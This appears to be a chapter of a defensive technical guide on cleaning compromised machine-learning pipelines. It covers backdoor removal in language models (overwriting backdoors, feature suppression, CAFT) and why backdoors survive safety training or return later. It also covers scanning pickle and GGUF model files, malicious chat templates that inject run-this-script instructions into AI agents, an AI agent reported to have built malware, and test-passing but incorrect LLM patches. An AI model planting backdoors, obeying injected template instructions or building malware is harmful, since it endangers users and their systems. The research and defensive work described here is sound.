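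Planting a second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. The original survived intact in about 15% and in a weaker form in 10%. In the other 19%, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action. A company should therefore give its own backdoor a harmless action, although the researchers used harmful ones.

The researchers then trained the model to ignore the new trigger and continue the user's task. Afterward, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs. When they instead trained the model to announce the new trigger and refuse the harmful action, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. The first method seems better, and it lowered the agents' success on normal tasks by only about four percentage points.

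Models with two to four backdoors were harder to clean. Planting another backdoor erased only 36% of the existing ones. Training the model to ignore the new trigger then brought the original backdoors below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

These are good results for a method that doesn't require knowing the original trigger. But Huang and colleagues could measure success because they had planted the original backdoors themselves, and a company without that knowledge couldn't tell whether the method had failed on its own model.

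### Suppressing features that backdoors share

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for a mechanism common to many backdoors. They tested six Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The triggers included rare strings, a stated year and the name of a country, and the hidden behaviors ranged from obeying harmful requests to refusing harmless ones.

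The researchers gave the same triggered prompts to a clean and a backdoored version of each model and used sparse autoencoders to find the features that differed most. In Qwen3-8B, five features recurred across at least two of three backdoors. To test whether these features caused the behavior, the researchers added or subtracted each one's direction d in the activations h:

h′ = h + αd

A negative α suppresses the feature. Suppressing one of the five features made a backdoor that gave dangerous advice to users in a certain country 79% less successful, and one that misjudged the sentiment of a text 96% less successful. Neither backdoor was used to choose the features. But no single feature worked against every backdoor, and when the attacker had edited the weights directly, the best reduction in success was 42%.

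The same kind of feature can flag triggered prompts. A classifier trained on one backdoor and applied to others had an AUC between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model. The best single feature for each model had an AUC between 0.70 and 0.87, though picking it presumably required knowing which prompts contained triggers. These scores are too low for a filter that has to find a rare trigger among thousands of ordinary messages.

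Blocking the shared features during fine-tuning worked much better. The technique, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), removes their directions from the activations while the model trains, so that a backdoor can't easily form around them. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Hidden behavior | Attack success, ordinary fine-tuning | Attack success, CAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys harmful requests | 95% | 3% |
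| Prints a fixed threatening message | 100% | 0% |
| Gives dangerous advice for one country | 89% | 2% |
| Misjudges sentiment | 100% | 9% |

CAFT did worse on backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests. On the smallest Gemma model, it reduced the success rate of the dangerous-advice backdoor only from 32% to 29%. The company could use CAFT when it fine-tunes the assistant on tickets it doesn't fully trust. CAFT works by stopping a backdoor from forming, so it wouldn't repair one that was already in the base model. Mahmoud and colleagues haven't tested it against an attacker who knows about it.

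### Why safety training can leave a backdoor in place

Training an assistant to refuse harmful requests and answer politely may not remove backdoors. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, as Bullwinkel and colleagues recount. Training corrects behavior that appears during training. If the trigger never appears, the model never misbehaves, and nothing pushes the weights behind the backdoor to change.

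Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause misbehavior and trains the model not to misbehave on them, even made the backdoors harder to detect. This is probably because the search finds phrases similar to the trigger but not the trigger itself, so the model learns to misbehave only on the exact trigger.

A backdoor may not survive later training, however. Souly and colleagues call the evidence on backdoors planted early in training inconclusive, and their experiments showed that training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. The company shouldn't assume that safety training has removed a backdoor, or that it can't remove one.

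### Why a removed backdoor can return

A repaired model may behave normally but still detect the trigger. Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of a cleaned agent that now answered normally. *LLM Forensics* (2026) gives a possible explanation. In models with a harmless language-switching backdoor, the features that detected the trigger were often separate from those that controlled the response. A repair can therefore disable the response but leave the detection in place, and later training might reconnect the two. As the previous section described, unlearned facts came back in a similar way after 50 steps of unrelated fine-tuning.

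Quantization can also activate a backdoor. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes image classifiers that passed Neural Cleanse in most tests at full precision but were flagged as backdoored once quantized. Fine-tuning can activate a backdoor too, according to the review of earlier attacks in *You Are the Trigger* (2026), so a downloaded model may seem clean until the company trains it on its own tickets. The company should therefore scan both the base model before fine-tuning and the finished, quantized assistant.

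A backdoor most commonly returns through the data. If the poisoned tickets remain in the export, the pipeline will train the backdoor into the next version of the assistant, no matter how well the company has repaired the current one.

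## Scanning and rebuilding model files

A malicious model file can do damage while a program is opening it, before anyone runs the model and supplies the trigger that a backdoor needs. The support assistant's base model comes in a file from an unknown source, so software has to check that file before anyone tests or fine-tunes the model. If the file is unsafe, software can often recover the weights by copying them into a new file.

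### Why opening a pickle file can run code

Python's pickle format can store almost any object, including a whole model, as instructions for rebuilding it. The format has 68 kinds of instruction, and Python carries them out in order when a program loads the file. Most create ordinary objects such as numbers and lists, but a few import a Python function by name and call it.

Libraries have good reasons to use those few. For example, a model's class may keep its weights in a separate file and name a function that reads them. Python writes the function's name and arguments into the pickle, then calls the function to restore the weights when someone loads the pickle. But a pickle can also name a function that runs operating-system commands, and Python will call it with all the permissions of the program that opened the file. On the company's training server, those permissions probably include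 access to the ticket database.

Attackers can abuse other formats, but they mostly use pickle. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) cites a finding that 95% of the malicious models observed on Hugging Face relied on pickle.

### Safetensors and GGUF

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as a replacement. A safetensors file contains a header, which lists the name, shape and position of each tensor (a block of numbers), followed by the numbers themselves. It contains no instructions to carry out. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) explains that the file also has no spare room, because the loader rejects a file whose declared tensors don't fill it exactly.

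GGUF followed in 2023 and is used by llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. GGUF puts everything in one file, which NobodyWho considers its main attraction, whereas a safetensors model needs several separate settings files. A GGUF file contains, in order, a header, a metadata table, a tensor table, padding and the weights. The metadata usually includes a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives.

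GGUF has no known instruction that runs arbitrary code on loading, but it is less strict than safetensors. Programs such as llama.cpp read the parts of the file that the header points to and ignore the rest, so someone can add data after the last tensor and the model will still load without a warning and give the same outputs.

### How many models still use pickle

In *PICKLEBALL*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) checked whether the safer formats had made pickle obsolete. At ten points over about two years, they recorded the formats used by Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, the last month of the study, about 44.9% of 16,661 repositories contained a pickle file. Pickle-only repositories together had more than 400 million downloads a month, and 29 of them were among the 100 most downloaded.

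The 44.9% figure somewhat overstates the danger, because many of those repositories also offer a safetensors copy, and a program that loads that copy never opens the pickle. Most large language models now come in safetensors or GGUF format, but Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of recent models that included an extra pickle file recording the training settings.

### Lists of forbidden functions

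The oldest defense is a scanner that looks for dangerous functions. Picklescan, an open-source scanner that Hugging Face runs on every uploaded file, works roughly like this:

1. Find the pickle data, which may sit inside a larger file. (A PyTorch model file is a zip archive with a pickle in it.)
2. Read the instructions without carrying them out, and note every function they import.
3. Compare those functions with a fixed list, and label the file safe, suspicious or unsafe.

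The scanner detects which functions a file names but not what the file uses them for. The Python function `getattr`, which fetches a part of an object, could help an attacker, but it also appears in the settings files that Hugging Face's transformers library saves automatically. Ohayon and colleagues report that about 98% of the "unsafe" labels on Hugging Face are wrong, and they attribute the errors to functions like this one.

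Scanners also still miss some malicious files.

### Lists of permitted functions

A restricted loader uses a list of allowed functions rather than forbidden ones. PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, has had one, called the weights-only loader, since version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6. It carries out a pickle's instructions as usual, but when an instruction refers to a function, the loader checks for it in a short list of PyTorch functions needed to rebuild weights. If the function isn't there, loading stops with an error.

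This test rejects unknown functions, whether they are malicious or harmless. Kellas and colleagues measured how often it blocks harmless models. Of the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle files, they could trace the files in 1,426, and they compared the functions those files used with PyTorch's list. In 219 repositories (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that the loader refuses. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

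Users can add functions to the list by hand, but they have to work out for themselves which ones are safe. Some libraries turn the restricted loader off in their own code, so users don't get to choose. The text-analysis library flair does this because its models won't load otherwise. Hugging Face's scanner marks one flair model as suspicious, and Kellas and colleagues had to read the model's instructions and the library's source code to determine that it was harmless. The model has been downloaded more than a million times, and few of its users will have done the same.

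### Policies derived from library code

PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, makes a separate list of permitted functions for each library. A harmless flair model should need only what flair's code needs to rebuild a model, and that code is public. PickleBall works in five steps:

1. Start with the class that the library uses for its models, and put it in a queue.
2. Take a class from the queue. If it names a function for rebuilding itself, permit that function and add the types of its arguments to the queue.
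3. If it doesn't, permit the class itself, and add its subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.
4. Repeat until the queue is empty. The result is one list of things a pickle may import and a shorter list of things it may call.
5. Load the model with a modified version of Python's pickle module that enforces both lists.

Python lets programs attach new kinds of data to an object at any time, so reading the source code can't reveal everything a harmless model contains. PickleBall therefore replaces a forbidden import with an inert stand-in and raises an error only if something tries to use it. Twelve flair models contained leftover training records that PickleBall hadn't predicted, but the models still loaded because nothing used the records.

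The policies are looser than the models require. The policy for huggingsound, a speech library, allowed 767 different imports and 61 different calls, while the 17 test models used only 3 imports and 2 calls. Most of the 61 allowed calls presumably come from PyTorch's own list, which is built into PickleBall because PyTorch is too complicated for PickleBall to analyze fully.

Generating a policy took a median of 14 seconds per library, and enforcing it added less than half a millisecond to a typical load. But five of the 16 libraries tested first needed roughly 10 to 100 lines each changed by hand, because the analysis software couldn't read some newer Python code. A company would also have to regenerate the policy whenever the library changed.

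### PickleBall's test

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones, most of which other researchers had found on Hugging Face. It stopped all 84 malicious models and correctly loaded 201 of the harmless ones (79.8%). PyTorch's loader also stopped all 84, but loaded only 157 of the harmless ones (62.3%).

This advantage comes entirely from four libraries: flair, PyAnnote and two versions of the image-recognition software YOLO. PyTorch's loader rejected all 95 models from these libraries, while PickleBall loaded 46. On the other 12 libraries, PyTorch's loader loaded every model and PickleBall failed on two. If the company's models come from one of those 12, PickleBall adds work with no benefit. It helps only partly with YOLO, where it still rejected 44 of 63 models, mainly because their files used inconsistent names for the same functions.

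The perfect score against malicious models should hold up reasonably well, because PickleBall blocks any function outside its policy rather than trying to recognize particular attacks. Someone might still be able to do harm with permitted functions alone. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but don't rule it out. They also assume that the library's code can be trusted. Ohayon and colleagues object that if an attacker has tampered with that code, PickleBall will permit whatever the attacker put there.

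### A learned classifier

SafePickle, which Ohayon and colleagues presented in February 2026, detects malicious pickle files without a list of functions. It reads a file's instructions without executing them and calculates what share belongs to each of the 68 kinds. A classifier trained on labeled files then uses these shares to predict whether the file is malicious. The idea is that a file built to run a command has a different mix of instructions from one built to restore a model.

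The best version, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), was trained on 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face. On held-out files from the same collection, it caught 87.5% of the malicious files and passed 96.9% of the harmless ones. It also flagged nine files that imitated published attacks on scanners, and it took less than a millisecond per file.

It did much worse on PickleBall's collection, where it caught 93.0% of the malicious files but passed only 60.8% of the harmless ones. The results below are for other tools on nearly the same files. Ohayon and colleagues measured Picklescan and SafePickle, and Kellas and colleagues measured the other three.

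| Tool | Method | Malicious files stopped | Harmless files passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picklescan | Forbidden functions | 97.2% | 92.6% |
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 89.3% | 93.7% |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | Permitted functions | 100% | 62.3% |
| PickleBall | Policy from library code | 100% | 79.8% |
| SafePickle | Learned classifier | 93.0% | 60.8% |

Ohayon and colleagues nevertheless report that SafePickle beat PickleBall on this collection, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 81.22% against 76.09%. SafePickle's score doesn't fit the rates they give. Applied to the 82 malicious and 255 harmless files they count in the collection, those rates imply 76 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, for a precision of 43% and an F1 score of about 59%. The same calculation for PickleBall gives 76%, as reported. On these files, SafePickle seems to have done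 worse than PickleBall, and worse than Picklescan, which scored 86.79%.

Scanner results also depend heavily on how researchers run the tool and which files they choose. ModelScan wrongly flagged 16 of 252 harmless files when Kellas and colleagues ran it, but in the *SafePickle* experiments it flagged every harmless file in almost the same collection. Picklescan passed 92.6% of the harmless files in that collection but none of those in SafePickle's own collection.

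PyTorch's loader is the sensible default for the company. It is free, it stopped every malicious file in the test, and its mistakes are visible because it produces an error message when it refuses a model, whereas a scanner gives no warning when it misses a malicious file. If the loader refuses a model that the company needs, the next step is to look for a safetensors version, and to consider PickleBall if there isn't one.

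### Converting a pickle to safetensors

Conversion removes the instructions and keeps the numbers. An automated system can do it in this order:

1. Download one exact version of the model and record its hash.
2. Open the pickle with a restricted loader, on a machine that has no passwords and no network connection.
3. Copy the tensors into a safetensors file.
4. Load both files on the same machine and compare them, number by number.
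5. Delete the pickle from every place where the pipeline could load it, and record the new file's hash next to the old one.

The check in step 4 is much stronger than any available for unlearning or backdoor removal. Conversion shouldn't change any weights, so any difference means a mistake.

People often skip step 5. Kellas and colleagues note that publishers who convert a model tend to keep the pickle for older programs, and repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month. An older program in the company's pipeline may keep opening the pickle long after someone has recorded the problem as fixed.

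Conversion can also fail at step 2, because a restricted loader refuses some models. Opening those requires PickleBall, or an ordinary loader on a machine that the company is prepared to erase afterward. Safetensors stores only weights, so if the model has an unusual design, the program that loads it also needs the publisher's code, which may be just as dangerous as the pickle was.

### A conversion service as a target

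A service that repairs hostile files has to open them, which makes it a good target for attackers. Hugging Face ran a service that converted pickled models to safetensors and then used a bot account to propose the new file to the model's owner. In February 2024, the security company HiddenLayer showed that a malicious pickle could run code inside this service during conversion. An attacker could then tamper with other people's models while the service converted them, and could also steal the bot's credentials and propose changes to any repository on the site under the bot's name.

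Model owners had reason to accept the bot's proposals because its purpose was to make models safer. Attackers could have used the weakness to exploit that trust and spread malicious models. A company that automates conversion should start a fresh, isolated machine for each file and have a separate program, which never opens a pickle, publish the result, so that a malicious file can corrupt only its own conversion.

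### Malspark's scan of Hugging Face

Pickle scanners are little help with GGUF files, which contain no pickle. On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for malicious GGUF files. Düzgün reports that it found five, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total by the next day. The scan also examined 572,184 chat templates, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026).

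Two of the five models came from an account called Mir2k and had a Windows program attached after the last tensor. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and give an outsider control of the computer. It started only if the user ran a line of code that the chat template told the model to put at the beginning of every answer. The other three models, from a second account, targeted AI agents. When a user's message contained a common phrase, their templates inserted a false instruction to download and run a script.

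The title of Düzgün's report describes the downloads as "2400+ Victims", but the text says that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, nobody knows how many computers were infected. The number could be far below the 2,428 downloads, because infection required users to run a strange command or let an agent run one.

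Hugging Face disabled all five repositories within days. On 29 November, Cornelißen still found one of the models on Ollama, another model-sharing site, by matching the file's hash to the one in Malspark's report. Disabling a repository also doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded, so the company would have to search its own servers and stores for matching hashes.

### False alarms at the scale of a model hub

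About 226,310 of the scanned repositories contained GGUF files, as Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports. Suppose a scanner catches all five malicious ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. That rate would be excellent by the standards of the pickle scanners above, but it still produces about 226 false alarms:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Real cases | Share of alerts that are real |
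|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,263 | 5 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 226 | 5 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 23 | 5 | 18% |
| 0.001% | 2 | 5 | 69% |

For half the alerts to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than one repository in about 45,000. Staff could review 231 alerts by hand once, but if a site that receives thousands of uploads a day blocked every flagged file, most of the files it blocked would be harmless.

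The same arithmetic can explain why 98% of the "unsafe" labels on pickle files were wrong. If one file in 640 were malicious, a scanner with Picklescan's rates in the table of tools would produce 98% false alarms among the files it flagged.

Narrow checks can do better. One scanner on PyPI, the main site for Python packages, examines only chat templates. In a trial by its developers, it marked 28 repositories as failing, and a review found no false alarms among them. Twenty-four of the templates contained code that would run in a vulnerable program, and the other four were backdoors that researchers had made for tests. The trial left out 1,118 cases that the scanner couldn't read or access, so it doesn't show how many bad templates there were in total.

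### Rebuilding a GGUF file

Rebuilding avoids much of the false-alarm problem because the company can rebuild every file without first deciding which ones are malicious. Removing bytes that no program reads can't damage a harmless model. Malspark published a tool, gguf-radar, along with the scan. The tool checks the chat template and any hidden bytes without running anything, then writes a clean file with the same weights.

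The format's table of tensors gives the position and size of each tensor, so software can easily calculate where the last one ends. If a model's weights end at byte 5,000,000,000 and the file is 5,011,000,000 bytes long, the model does not use the last 11 million bytes. A rebuild copies the tensors into a new file that ends after the last one. As with conversion, software can confirm that every weight is identical.

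The chat template is harder, since the model needs one and a program can't always tell an unusual template from a malicious one. ThreatRoundup recommends replacing the file's template with a reviewed one, which llama.cpp lets users supply. Reading a template for each model would take the company little work because it runs only a few, whereas a site with half a million templates has to rely on scanners.

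gguf-radar itself deserves some caution. Cornelißen hadn't tested it, pointed out that its code had been public for only two days, and advised reading that code and running the tool in isolation. After what happened to Hugging Face's conversion service, that seems right for any tool whose job is to open hostile files.

The company should also rebuild and check the model file again whenever it downloads a new version. Mir2k uploaded its models with harmless templates on 22 and 24 November and replaced them on 26 November. A reviewer who checked only the template on the first day would have found nothing wrong. Using one version, identified by its hash, prevents a later swap, but a matching hash shows only that the file is unchanged. Mir2k's early versions already contained the Windows program.

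### What a new file leaves untouched

Converting or rebuilding a model file copies the weights exactly, including any backdoor in them. It may also leave the chat template unchanged. Safetensors models have the same kind of template as GGUF models, but in a separate file beside the weights, which a converter that handles only weights will not open. Hodgkinson makes the general point in *Trust at Inference Time* that a template or a standing instruction can change a model's behavior even if the weights are clean.

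Code from a model's publisher is a more direct danger. Some models need Python files from their own repository, and Hugging Face's libraries will run those files if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. The security company JFrog found such an attack on 24 November 2026, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). An account had published a fake version of a small Llama model whose configuration file pointed to the account's own Python code. With the setting on, the code ran before the program read any weights. It collected passwords and keys from the computer and uploaded them to a Hugging Face repository.

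The account had also put the same code in two pickle files, which PyTorch's default loader would have blocked. A company that relied only on the loader would still have been exposed to the Python files. Five hours later, the account published a second model that contained no weights, so there was nothing to convert, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The first model is known to have stolen data from only one computer, which belonged to its maker. JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built the model, tested it on itself, and published its own keys in the process.

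Until May 2026, leaving `trust_remote_code` off didn't always protect users of diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes several flaws that let a malicious repository run code on any computer that loaded it. OSV's advisory *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) confirms that this could happen even when the user had explicitly refused remote code.

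*Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) traces the flaws to a common cause. The library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so anything that changed or went unnoticed between the two got through. In one case, the gap was about 0.3 seconds between two downloads from the same repository. Hugging Face closed the gaps in version 0.38.0 by moving the check to the step that loads the code, so companies using an older version have to update the library.

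The same mistake is easy to make in a company's own pipeline. If a scanner checks a model on Hugging Face and the training server then downloads it again, the server may receive a file that was never scanned. It is safer to download the model once, then scan and load that copy, although one of the diffusers flaws also affected local copies. Since any of these checks can fail, the program that loads new models should have few credentials to steal and no way to send them out. In JFrog's example, the stolen keys went to Hugging Face itself, so blocking unknown addresses isn't enough. The server rarely needs permission to upload to the site, only to download from it.

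## Repairing code, dependencies and credentials

The company's own code can undo the cleaning of a model file. A training script may still open last year's pickle file with the safety check turned off, or contain the password to the ticket database. Software can find and repair many such faults, but some habits of machine-learning teams make this harder than in ordinary programs.

### How machine-learning projects differ

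Much machine-learning code begins in a notebook, a document that mixes code, notes and results. A data scientist runs pieces of the code in any order and changes them after seeing the output. If the experiment works, someone may put the same code into service without rewriting it, and code that had only opened its author's own files then has to handle files from strangers. Notebooks also save their output, so if someone prints a password to check it and then deletes that line, the password can stay in the file until someone reruns the code or clears the output.

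Another common fault is an exposed model server. To try out a model, an engineer may start a server that doesn't require a password. If it accepts connections from any address, anyone who finds it can query the model, and some servers also let visitors load a new model. The fix is usually a line or two of configuration that limits the addresses and requires a login. A code scanner can't detect a server that someone started by hand, but the network scan used for the inventory can.

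Library updates can change a model's results without raising an error. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order of addition can change the sum. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A new version of a library may add the same numbers in a different order to save time. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this tiny difference can change which one a language model picks, and the rest of the reply depends on that token.

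### What NVIDIA found on Kaggle

Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, has published a collection of its users' code. A security team at NVIDIA analyzed about 3.5 million Python files and notebooks from it, which users had run between April 2020 and August 2023. The team used TruffleHog to search for credentials and Semgrep to search for risky code patterns. Semgrep couldn't read notebooks, so the team first converted them to plain Python files. That kind of conversion normally drops the saved output, so a secret scanner should read the original notebook, as TruffleHog did here.

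TruffleHog found more than 140 different credentials that still worked, for services including OpenAI, GitHub and Amazon's cloud. The team counted only credentials the tool confirmed were active, so the true number is probably higher.

The most common risk was unsafe loading. The team found more than 45,000 places where code loaded pickle files through popular libraries such as pandas and NumPy, but only nine files that directly imported ONNX, a safer format. One user's code loaded every file in a folder with pickle allowed, so any malicious file there would have run. The team also found misspelled library names, such as `panda` and `mathplotlib`. Attackers publish malicious packages under names like these to catch people who mistype.

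These counts overstate the danger in some ways. Many of the files are successive versions of the same notebook, and Kaggle ran all of them in temporary, isolated environments. NVIDIA expects only some of the findings to be exploitable. The files also predate PyTorch's switch to its restricted loader by default, although that change doesn't affect pandas or NumPy. NVIDIA also ran a similar analysis outside competition code, on more than 300 highly ranked machine-learning projects on GitHub, and found the same range of problems, including credentials in the code.

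### Rules for machine-learning libraries

A Semgrep rule is a pattern of code with blanks in it. The security company Trail of Bits studied the source code of many machine-learning libraries and wrote 11 such rules, which it describes in Trail of Bits' *Secure your machine learning with Semgrep*. One of them looks for this:

```
numpy.load(..., allow_pickle=$VALUE)
```

The dots match any other settings, and `$VALUE` captures the value the programmer wrote. The rule raises an alert if that value is `True` or a positive whole number, which Python treats as true. A rule that checked only for `True` would miss `allow_pickle=1`. The rule doesn't check where the file came from, so it also flags code that loads only the company's own data. It would miss a program that reads the setting from a configuration file.

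Five of the 11 rules concern pickle, and some of them catch uses that a programmer could easily overlook. For example, PyTorch's `broadcast_object_list` function shares data between machines that train a model together. It converts the data to pickle, so a malicious object could run code on every machine in the group. The documentation has a warning about this, but the function's name doesn't indicate that it uses pickle.

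Another rule detects a random-number fault that makes a model worse even without an attacker. Image models often train on randomly altered copies of each picture, which several worker processes prepare in parallel. If the code uses NumPy's random numbers, every worker can start from the same state and make the same changes. The program runs normally, but the model learns from less varied data than the team intended.

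### Replacing a leaked credential

Suppose a scan finds the ticket database's password in the training script. Deleting the line fixes only the current version. Git, the program most teams use to track changes, keeps the earlier versions, and anyone with a copy of the project can look them up. A team can rewrite the history, but that doesn't reach copies on other people's laptops, in log files or in saved notebook output. The password itself has to stop working:

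1. Find out what the password gives access to and which services use it.
2. Create a new one with only the permissions those services need.
3. Store it outside the code, for example in a secrets manager (a program that hands credentials to approved services), and switch the services over.
4. Revoke the old password and confirm that the database rejects it.
5. Search the database's logs for uses of the old password that nobody can explain.
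6. Remove it from the code, and from the history if that is practical.

If the script was ever public, the company should revoke the password first, even though the assistant will stop working for a while. Whether or not it was public, any service missing from the inventory, such as the marketing team's copy, will break when the password changes.

Revoking exposed credentials is easier to automate than most corrections. TruffleHog can test whether many kinds of credentials are active, which removes most false alarms, and repeating the test after revocation shows whether it worked. Reviewing the logs is harder to automate because someone has to decide whether an unusual late-night login came from an engineer.

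NVIDIA recommends services that issue short-lived tokens. A token that expires after an hour is useless to anyone who finds it in a year-old notebook. NVIDIA also recommends pre-commit hooks, checks that run on a developer's computer before a change enters the project's history. If a hook catches a password that has never left the machine, deleting the line is enough.

### Updating a vulnerable library

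When a library has a known vulnerability, the bill of materials shows which services use it. The usual correction is to install the nearest version that fixes the vulnerability. Software can do this automatically, but the update may change other things too.

For example, NumPy versions up to 1.16.0 loaded pickle files by default, which let a malicious data file run code. After a vulnerability report in 2019, the developers turned this off by default. Programs that relied on the old behavior now stop with an error. The quickest way to get them running again is to add `allow_pickle=True`, which brings the vulnerability back even in a fully updated library. A scanner that checks only version numbers would report the problem as fixed, but Trail of Bits' rule would catch it.

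Other changes produce no error. According to Trail of Bits, newer versions of PyTorch fixed the fault that applied identical random changes to training data. This is an improvement, but after the update the same training script produces different training data, and therefore a different model from the one the team tested.

Updating a library in a machine-learning project requires two kinds of test. The project's ordinary tests check that the code still runs. To check the model, the team can run the same weights with the old and new versions of the library on, say, 1,000 saved requests, always taking the most likely token. It should also run the old version twice, because parallel hardware can give slightly different results even when nothing has changed. If four replies differ between the two old runs and 60 differ between old and new, the update has probably affected the model's replies.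 Someone then has to judge whether the new replies are worse or only worded differently.

If the update changes how the software quantizes the weights, the company should also repeat the extraction test, because different rounding can restore memorized text that unlearning had suppressed.

NVIDIA also suggests keeping an internal store of approved libraries and letting projects install only from there. The team can then test each update once, and a mistyped `mathplotlib` would fail to install.

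### Repairing code with a language model

If the fault is in the company's own code, no update exists and someone has to write the repair. Language models can now do much of this work. The largest public test was the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). In the final in August 2025, seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on real open-source programs in which the organizers had planted flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied all seven and found that they repaired flaws in much the same way:

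1. Reproduce the fault by finding an input that makes the program fail. Systems often did this by fuzzing, which means feeding the program huge numbers of altered inputs.
2. Give the model the crash report and let it search the code for the cause.
3. Have the model write a patch.
4. Rebuild the program, try the failing input again and run the project's own tests. If anything goes wrong, return to the model with the error message.
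5. Discard duplicates, since one patch may fix several crashes, and submit the rest.

In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the competing systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to the agency's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the shares were 37% and 25%. The winner of the final, Atlantis, found 43 flaws and correctly patched 31, as its developers report in *ATLANTIS* (2025).

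DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this is the cost of any success, including a patch, proof that a flaw exists or a correct judgment on a bug report. The seven teams spent about $359,000, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw patched. One company would probably pay less per patch, because the teams were often solving the same problems, but a finished repair is still likely to cost well above $152.

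Many of the failures had causes outside the models. The network analyzer Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space to build, which probably disabled two of the leading systems. Other failures show a limit of the method. Every system failed on seven flaws in Java programs, four of which were infinite loops. A program stuck in a loop doesn't crash, so the model gets little information about where the fault is. Many machine-learning faults give it even less because the program neither crashes nor gets stuck, as when a training script prepares identical images.

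The systems also found 25 flaws that nobody had planted, by Zhang and colleagues' count, and patched 12. Afterward, DARPA paid the finalists to search widely used software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux. Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the tools, and one finalist, Theori, had signed agreements with fewer than five operators.

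### Why a passing patch can be wrong

Suppose the company's website lets customers download their attachments, and an attacker can request `../../passwords.txt` to reach a file outside the attachments folder. A model writes a patch that rejects any name containing `../`. That request now fails and all the tests pass. But the attacker can also write `../` as `%2e%2e%2f` in the web address, and if the program decodes the name after the new check, the attack still works.

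*PatchIsland* (2026) calls a patch "plausible" if it stops the known failure and passes the project's tests. A correct patch removes the flaw for every input without changing the program's other behavior. A plausible patch may still be incorrect because tests can try only some inputs.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave two simple repair agents all 63 planted flaws, each with its crash report and an input that triggered the flaw. One agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the other was MultiRetrieval, a small part of the winning system. Two experts then reviewed the patches that passed every automatic check.

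| Agent | Flaws with a passing patch | Rejected by experts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) | 33 |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (46%) | 31 |

A company that compared the two agents by tests passed would have chosen the worse one. The expert review also took far more effort than the repairs. Claude Code's patches cost $119.53 in model fees, but checking them took a person a week.

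The experts found five kinds of mistake:

| Mistake | Example |
|---|---|
| Treating the symptom | The patch stops an infinite loop after a fixed number of rounds and leaves its cause in place |
| Incomplete repair | The patch changes the file named in the crash report, but the program is built from a combined copy that still has the flaw |
| Changed behavior | The patch prevents a crash in an image library but gives pixels at the edges the wrong color |
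| New fault | The patch removes a line that frees memory, so the program gradually uses up more of it |
| Missing knowledge | The patch trusts the length that a network message states for itself, which an attacker can falsify |

Machine-learning teams should worry most about repairs that change the code's behavior. If the company's pipeline used that image library to read screenshots, the patch would slightly alter every image passed to the model. Nothing would crash, but the model might become a little less accurate. This is another reason to compare the model's outputs before and after a repair, even when the repair seems unrelated to the model.

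The complete systems in the final mostly did better than the two simple agents. Zhang and colleagues judged 16% of the winner's patches and 21% of the runner-up's to be wrong. The winner itself reported that the organizers accepted its patches for only 31 of the 42 flaws where it had a plausible one, a failure rate of 26%. It isn't clear why the two counts differ. Two other teams had more than two-thirds of their patches rejected, mostly because they submitted bursts of bad patches for one or two programs.

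The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several failing inputs, ask a model to criticize it, or fuzz the patched program for a few minutes to look for another way to exploit the flaw. Shellphish, one of the teams that fuzzed patched programs, had no patches rejected, although Zhang and colleagues think strict filtering and easier flaws also helped. In the download example, a second failing input with the encoded characters would have exposed the bad patch.

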